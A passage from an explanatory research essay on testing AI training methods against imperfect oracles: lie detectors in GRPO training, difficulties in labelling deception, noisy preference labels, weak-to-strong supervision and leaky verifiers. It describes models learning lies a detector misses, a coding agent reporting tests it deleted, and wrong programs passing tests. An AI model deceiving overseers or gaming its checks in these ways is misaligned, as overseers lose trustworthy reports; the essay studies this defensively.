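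These comparisons hold detection at 90% on the new data, which requires true labels to check. A team without those labels couldn't tell whether the shift had produced more false alarms or more missed lies. Missed lies are more dangerous because they can push the detector below the accuracy that keeps training safe, without a sudden rise in flagged replies to alert the team.

A cheaper version treats every flagged reply as a lie, so it doesn't need the expensive rater. In the 2025 experiments, it gave similar results at detection rates up to about 90%. Above that, truthful replies also began to lose points, and there were early signs that deception rose again. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the cheaper version worked about as well as the original, even in a test where the detector wrongly flagged up to half of truthful replies.

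Other studies give less reason to trust a high detection score. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports nearly perfect detectors for models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, but the 27-billion-parameter model's detector did no better than chance when the writing style changed. Training the detector on varied styles largely fixed this. Larger models were more vulnerable to style changes, the opposite of the trend in the DolusChat experiments.

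The published accuracy of a detector can be wrong. A well-known probe from early 2025 reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest statements. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments with GRPO, a detection rate of 96% would be comfortably safe, while 73% would be near the jump. The data and models differ, so these results don't predict what would happen with that probe, but a modest measurement error like this could change the decision to use a detector in training.

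### What a perfect detector would detect

Researchers can calculate these rates only if they know which replies are lies. This is easy in DolusChat, because anyone can check a reply against the background facts. But for the same reason, a program that reads the text could replace the detector. Developers mainly want lie detectors for *strategic deception*, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief, perhaps about facts that nobody else can check, to achieve some outcome.

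*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples they would need to test such a detector. To label an example, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and they often can't tell either from its words alone.

Some apparent deception may be only a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only to respond to the name, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may understand that it is fooling its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner looks sceptical. Researchers can vary a model's situation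 in a similar way, but they then have to establish what the model believes in each version.

Role-play also makes it hard to label answers as honest or dishonest. One test casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described its posture and its steady voice, as if writing a story. When told to stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to describing itself as Gemini. The benchmark would label its answer dishonest, even though the model may have been playing a part, as an actor does, rather than lying.

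One could also object that a language model has no fixed character behind its roles, so "only role-playing" may not mean the same thing for a model as for an actor. For safety, it may be more useful to ask whether the model would drop the role if real harm were at stake. That is hard to test without putting people at risk or letting the model detect that the danger is invented.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, and it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the original prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. Its claim to be Qwen would then be a mistake rather than a lie, even though it contradicts what Gemini says in other conversations.

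These disputes limit how precisely anyone can measure a detector. Suppose that 20% of the "lies" in a test set are really role-play or honest mistakes. A detector that catches every real lie and ignores everything else will score 80%, while one that scores 100% will be wrong about at least a fifth of the examples it flags. With GRPO, raising detection from 75% to 95% can determine whether training produces a deceptive model or an honest one, so labeling errors this large could hide whether a detector is accurate enough. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research group FAR.AI, defines a lie detector as a method that classifies whether a statement is a lie for the model in question. The definition is reasonable, but it leaves researchers to decide what counts as a lie for that model.

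A narrower target is any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Researchers can measure this for many plain facts, for example by asking about the same fact in many ways and checking whether the model acts on its answers. Smith and colleagues think this approach is promising, but it doesn't remove the problems of role-play and changing beliefs. It would also miss a model that misleads people with true statements.

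Cooney and colleagues used this narrower definition and checked whether existing models trained to lie held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They found little evidence that most of them did. They therefore trained 13 models that state their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning and deny them in their answers. One of these models believed that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but said it didn't know her gender when she asked.

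Detectors that had worked well on models prompted to lie did much worse on these models. Cooney and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed. Guessing scores 0.5. For detectors that used the model's internal activity or the probabilities of its answers, balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Even at 0.65, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of honest statements catches only 40% of lies. That is barely above the naive break-even point of one third, even though nobody had trained these models to evade the detectors.

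An AI judge that read the models' reasoning did better, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the method is partly circular, because verifying a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection. A test set built this way can only contain lies that people already know how to detect. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still be useful alongside other ways of auditing it.

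A perfect score on honest examples doesn't show which property a detector has learned. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the detectors learned from examples in which the true answer was always the one the model was supposed to give. A detector of truth and a detector of the prescribed answer give the same results on such data, but they rank the options in opposite orders on two-option questions where the model is supposed to give the wrong answer. Two versions of the same detector, both perfect on unseen honest examples, scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same later trials, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is like the example of Ann's tea, where opposite values explained the same behaviour, except that here the two properties can be told apart by testing examples in which they differ.

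Smith and colleagues think that detecting strategic deception is possible, since people can identify it in intelligent animals. They suggest studying AI agents that act as well as talk. If a coding agent reports that it ran the tests, but the record shows that it deleted them, its actions are evidence about what it knew when it made the report. Those actions don't establish whether it meant to deceive, and *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) suggests also comparing how a model behaves when it has more or less to gain from deception. Such cases would still be a small and unusual sample, but researchers could label them more confidently than conversations in which a model's words are the only evidence of its beliefs.

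## Which errors to add when making an oracle worse

Cundy and Gleave weakened their lie detector by moving its threshold, so the lies it missed had something in common. AlpacaFarm flipped 25% of its labels at random. These two kinds of error can lead to opposite conclusions, because only random errors average out.

### The same 10% in two places

Suppose a model has to learn the right answer to each of ten kinds of question. It gets the same number of labelled examples of each kind and adopts whichever label is most common. In one dataset, a random 10% of the labels for each kind are wrong. The most common label is right 99.1% of the time with five examples of a kind, and 99.97% of the time with eleven. With enough data, the model learns the right answer for every kind.

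In another dataset, every label is right for nine of the kinds and wrong for the tenth. The error rate is still 10%, so a researcher who checks a random sample of labels will see no difference in the error rate. But the first example of the tenth kind teaches the model the wrong answer, and further examples reinforce it.

More data can even do harm. If 51% of the labels for one kind of case are wrong, a model trained on few examples still gets that kind right almost half the time, while a model trained on unlimited examples always gets it wrong. If wrong labels make up 10% of the data and are spread so that they are 51% of the labels for each kind they affect, they can make the model wrong on about 19.6% of all cases.

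The amount of data matters for random errors too. For the most common label to be right 99% of the time, a model needs five labels for each kind of example if 10% of labels are wrong, about 130 if 40% are wrong, and about 535 if 45% are wrong. A method that fails with 40% random errors may only need more data.

### Six simulated teachers

Researchers who train simulated robots have compared several kinds of error. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher picks the better of two short clips of the robot. A reward model learns from these choices, and the robot learns from the reward model, much as a chatbot does. The robot supplies new clips as it improves. Earlier studies had often simulated a perfect teacher with access to the true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared this teacher with five others.

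| Teacher | Response to two clips |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Usually picks the better clip, less reliably when they are close |
| Mistaken | Answers like the perfect teacher, but gets a random 10% wrong |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip earns much reward |
| Tie-calling | Calls a tie if the rewards are close |

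The short-sighted teacher gives each step 10% less weight than the next one, so in a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on four tasks: walking with a two-legged robot (Walker), walking with a four-legged robot (Quadruped), pressing a button with a robot arm, and sweeping a ball into a hole with a robot arm. Teachers that gave wrong labels often made performance much worse. But on Quadruped, the teachers that skipped comparisons and those that called ties did better than the perfect teacher.

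In a similar comparison in *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the Quadruped robot trained with PEBBLE scored 620 out of a possible 1,000 with the perfect teacher, 743 with the tie-calling teacher and 776 with the skipping teacher. These are averages of only five runs, which varied a great deal, and another algorithm, MRN, did slightly worse with both imperfect teachers than with the perfect one. Still, the PEBBLE scores suggest, like the results of Razin and colleagues on reward models, that a perfect oracle doesn't always give the highest score.

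This is probably because the perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good. Its label doesn't show how close they were, so the reward model learns from a trivial difference as if it were large. Marking a tie records that the clips are close, and skipping removes pairs in which neither robot is doing anything useful.

### Where performance breaks down

Cheng and colleagues also measured what happens to PEBBLE as the share of randomly flipped labels rises.

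| Task | Perfect teacher | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (score) | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped (score) | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Button Press (success rate) | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammer (success rate) | 37% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

On the button-pressing task, random errors did little harm at a rate of 10%, but at 20% the success rate had fallen by three quarters. On Quadruped, a 10% error rate halved the score. Testing one error rate on one task therefore shows little about how robust a method is, and the steps between rates need to be small enough to find a sudden drop.

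Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, also called RIME, adds a filter to PEBBLE. The filter discards labels that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions, or reverses them in extreme cases. With 30% of labels flipped and twice as many comparisons as in the table, the robot pressed the button in 80% of attempts with the filter and 22% without it.

Extra data helped less when errors were very common. With 40% of labels flipped, ten times as many comparisons raised RIME's score on Walker only from 498 to 555. This is partly because learning with 40% random errors requires far more labels, as in the example of the ten kinds of question. The robot's behaviour also determines which clips the teacher sees, so early mistakes can affect later data.

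People's errors may be easier to tolerate than random ones. Five students with no knowledge of robotics compared clips of a simulated one-legged robot learning to do backflips. They disagreed with an expert's scoring formula in nearly 40% of comparisons, but with RIME the robot still learned to do consecutive backflips from only 100 comparisons. The task was different, so this isn't a direct comparison with random errors. The students may have disagreed with the formula mostly about clips that were almost equally good, and some of their "errors" may have been reasonable opinions about what a good backflip looks like.

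### Equal error rates, unequal harm

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made the comparison more directly. They fixed the share of wrong labels and varied which labels were wrong. The table gives RIME's average scores over five runs with 30% of labels wrong. (Cheetah is a running task.)

| Which labels are wrong | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
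|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Mostly pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs the reward model is least sure about | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Labels chosen to get past the filter | 550 | 408 | 85 |

The scores vary widely between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even so, random errors gave the lowest average on Walker and the highest on the other two tasks. An experiment with only random errors would have been too pessimistic about Walker and too optimistic about the others.

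Surprisingly, labels chosen to get past the filter did less harm on Walker than random ones. They were the wrong labels closest to the reward model's current predictions, which made them hard for the filter to catch, but they weren't selected for how badly they would make the robot walk. An optimiser that looks for the worst errors should therefore judge them by the final result.

The filter also shows the danger of developing a method against only one kind of error. Li and colleagues tested RIME against three algorithms without a filter, using various kinds and rates of error. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

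They also used real components as teachers, in this case models that can interpret images. In one task, the learner had to keep a pole upright, with scores closer to zero being better. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the wrong answer in 45.8% of comparisons, yet the learner scored −201. With random errors at the same rate, the learner scored only −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little harm.

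A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, was wrong only 7% of the time, but the learner reached −158, compared with −22 for random errors at the same rate. That result is from a single run and may be a fluke. On a harder task, putting a football into a goal with a robot arm, no teacher was good enough, whether its errors were real or random. A real component's errors can clearly be much less harmful than random ones and may sometimes be more harmful, so the error rate alone isn't enough to predict whether a method will work.

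### Weak models as supervisors

Realistic errors can also come from a less capable model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels and treated its accuracy as the ceiling for the student's.

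They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 50%. It is zero if the student does no better than its supervisor.

The students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 had a median PGR of about 25%. This rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. Results were weaker on other tasks, with PGR close to zero on chess puzzles with the smallest supervisors and usually about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

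The experiment used true labels in several places. The ceiling needs them only to measure the result. Training the supervisor on them is a greater concern, since people supervising a model on problems beyond their own ability would have no correct answers to learn from. The researchers also checked accuracy against the true labels many times while developing their methods, although they held back GPT-4 and about half the language tasks to limit the effect. Their confidence term relied on knowing that half the examples in each dataset had each label, which made a significant difference in only a few cases.

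Early stopping could have been a more serious answer leak. A student trained on weak labels often improves at first and then gets worse as it learns the supervisor's mistakes, so stopping when its true accuracy peaks would inflate the result. The main experiments avoided this by using agreement with the weak labels to decide when to stop on the language tasks, and by not using early stopping on the other two tasks. Burns and colleagues tried stopping based on true labels just to measure how much it would help, and said that it "cheats". It raised PGR by about 10 percentage points on the language tasks compared with stopping based on weak labels.

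The researchers also tested which errors a student learns to copy. In one set of experiments, a simple classifier learned to answer science questions from a language model's internal activity. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own inputs, the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly and barely improved on it. When the labels were equally accurate but their errors came from random flips, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to a supervisor's labels, the student recovered to roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, because it averaged out the random errors and kept the consistent ones.

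In another experiment, they added a sentence to each language question stating the weak model's opinion, so that the student could copy the supervisor by reading that sentence. The labels were as accurate as before, but average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence term.

Results with weak models as supervisors may therefore look better than results with human supervisors would. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But a highly capable model trained on a vast amount of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes. Burns and colleagues say this may be a major difference between their setup and the problem they care about. They also point out that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits its labels should copy the supervisor perfectly, which would bring PGR to zero.

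Later theory supports this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and finds that the main limits come from the weak supervisor and the training objective. It recommends a supervisor with well-calibrated confidence and warns against training the student for too long. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same three training steps and measure as standard, so the questions about how the procedure uses true labels still matter.

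By 2026, Anthropic had published work on an automated weak-to-strong researcher, which Bowkis and colleagues cite. Automation makes repeated checks against true labels a bigger concern. If a program tries 1,000 equally good methods and keeps the one with the highest measured PGR, that method will look about 3.2 standard errors better than average by luck alone. Testing it on a fresh set of tasks at the end would reveal this.

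### Verifiers that slow training or reverse it

Reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems usually uses a verifier to decide which answers to reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rate or Fate?* whether a verifier's errors only slow learning or can make a model worse. In their analysis, the answer depends on Youden's index, the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (J = T − F).

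They analysed GRPO, the method from the lie-detector experiments, with a reward of 1 or 0 for each answer. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the answers to the same question and divides by the standard deviation, σ. On average, right answers then score J/σ higher than wrong ones. If p is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, it changes at a rate of

−η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. With T = 0.6 and F = 0.4, the model eventually learns to answer correctly. With these rates swapped, it eventually gets everything wrong.

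When J is positive, errors mostly slow training. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as long with J = 0.5 as with a perfect verifier. The type of error also matters late in training. Reducing the remaining wrong answers tenfold takes about three times as many steps if the verifier accepts every right answer, but ten times as many if it rejects some. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

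This is much more optimistic than the result for repeated sampling, where a verifier that accepted every right answer and 2% of wrong ones had a ceiling of 34% on a hard problem. The same verifier has J = 0.98, so in theory training against it should eventually produce a model that is always right. Training can do better because it applies the verifier repeatedly, starting each time from a better model, while sampling applies it only once.

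But the theory treats all wrong answers to a question as equally likely to pass, whereas a wrong program that passes its unit tests once will usually pass them every time. Suppose 50% of a model's programs are right, and the tests accept 90% of those. Another 40% of the programs are wrong and always fail, and the remaining 10% are wrong but always pass. Then T is 0.9, F is 0.2 and J is 0.7, which looks safe.

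Suppose, as a simplification, that each round of training multiplies each type of program's share in proportion to how often it passes. Accuracy jumps from 50% to 82% after one round, because the programs that always fail disappear. The remaining wrong programs pass more often than the right ones, so accuracy then declines, falling below 50% after 16 rounds and to about 17% after 30. If the tests accepted every right program, accuracy would rise to 83% and stay there. It is therefore safer to compare right answers with the type of wrong answer that passes most often, because an average over all wrong answers can hide the problem. Training with GRPO and a lie detector had a similar problem, because the model could learn to tell the lies that the detector missed.

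Evidence from real unit tests is somewhat reassuring. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models with weak test suites that accepted some wrong programs. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common in any family, and they seemed to become rarer in one. This fits the theory for a positive J. The study still warns against relying on averages, because the effect wasn't uniform. It also found that the tasks whose tests accepted the most wrong programs were largely the same across model families, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75. Testing with a second model is therefore unlikely to reveal a completely different set of weaknesses.

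Researchers can also correct for errors whose rates they know. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the two error rates separately and adjust training for them. Both of their corrections improved results with artificial and real verifier errors. But a correction based on two overall rates can't identify which accepted programs are wrong, so it offers little protection when one type of wrong program always passes.

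### A procedure for making the oracle worse

These results suggest an order in which to test an idea. In the earlier example of a critic and a judge of programs, suppose the method has worked with unit tests in place of the judge.

1. Measure the best available judge on programs known to be right or wrong. Record the two error rates separately and for each kind of problem. The sample has to be large enough, because a judge that makes no mistakes on 100 wrong programs could still have a false positive rate of about 3% (at 95% confidence).
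2. Add random errors to the oracle in small steps, and repeat the test with different amounts of data. This shows whether a failure is one that more data could fix.
3. Replace the random errors with errors copied from a real judge. To get a lower error rate, correct a random share of the judge's mistakes. To get a higher one, use a weaker judge or a looser threshold for acceptance.
4. Let an optimiser choose the same number of errors so as to do the most damage to the final result. A cheaper approach is to train a model against the judge, collect the wrong programs that the judge accepts, and add more of that type.
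5. At each step, compare the method with a baseline, and find the error rate at which it stops being better. A critic that writes gibberish, with the same judge, is a useful extra control.

The table shows invented results for a model that solves 62% of problems without this training. For simplicity, the judge accepts every correct program, and only its false positive rate varies.

| False positive rate | Random errors | Errors copied from a real judge | Errors chosen by an optimiser |
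|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 10% | 77% | 73% | 64% |
| 20% | 75% | 66% | 53% |
| 30% | 72% | 58% | 45% |

With random errors, the method beats the baseline at every rate tested. With copied errors, it breaks even at about 25%, and with chosen errors at about 12%. If the best available judge has a false positive rate of 15%, the method should work unless training seeks out the judge's weaknesses, in which case it could fail. To address that risk, the researchers need to get the judge's false positive rate below about 12% or limit the optimisation pressure.

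The fourth step's answer is provisional, because a stronger optimiser might find worse errors and lower the break-even point further. The 12% figure is therefore only an upper bound on the safe rate. The copied errors also need updating as training goes on, since the judge will assess programs unlike those in the original sample.

### What the procedure cannot show

Researchers can copy only the errors they know about. Suppose experts can check 95% of programs, and a judge is wrong about 2% of those. Its overall error rate could be anything from 1.9% to 6.9%, depending on how many of the other 5% it gets wrong. The upper figure may still look acceptable, but it would mean that the judge was wrong about every program experts can't check, as with the tenth kind of question. These may well be the programs for which people most need a judge. An optimiser can search for errors only among the programs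 experts can check, because it needs true labels to recognise them.

Errors can also grow as models become more capable. Iyengar found that unit tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs written by stronger models. If a judge's false positive rate were 5% today and doubled with each new generation of models, it would exceed a limit of 12% after two generations. Repeating the measurement for several generations would reveal such a trend, but wouldn't show whether it will continue. If models suddenly gained a new ability, such as recognising which judge is reading the program, the earlier figures could become useless.

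If the component doesn't exist yet, researchers have no errors to copy and don't know what accuracy is attainable, so they can't compare it with the break-even point. They can still work out how accurate the component would have to be, which gives its developers a target. To tell whether a detector of strategic deception had reached that target, they would also need reliable examples of deception. For a model of human error, the error rate depends on normative assumptions, so researchers who make different assumptions could get different rates for the same model.
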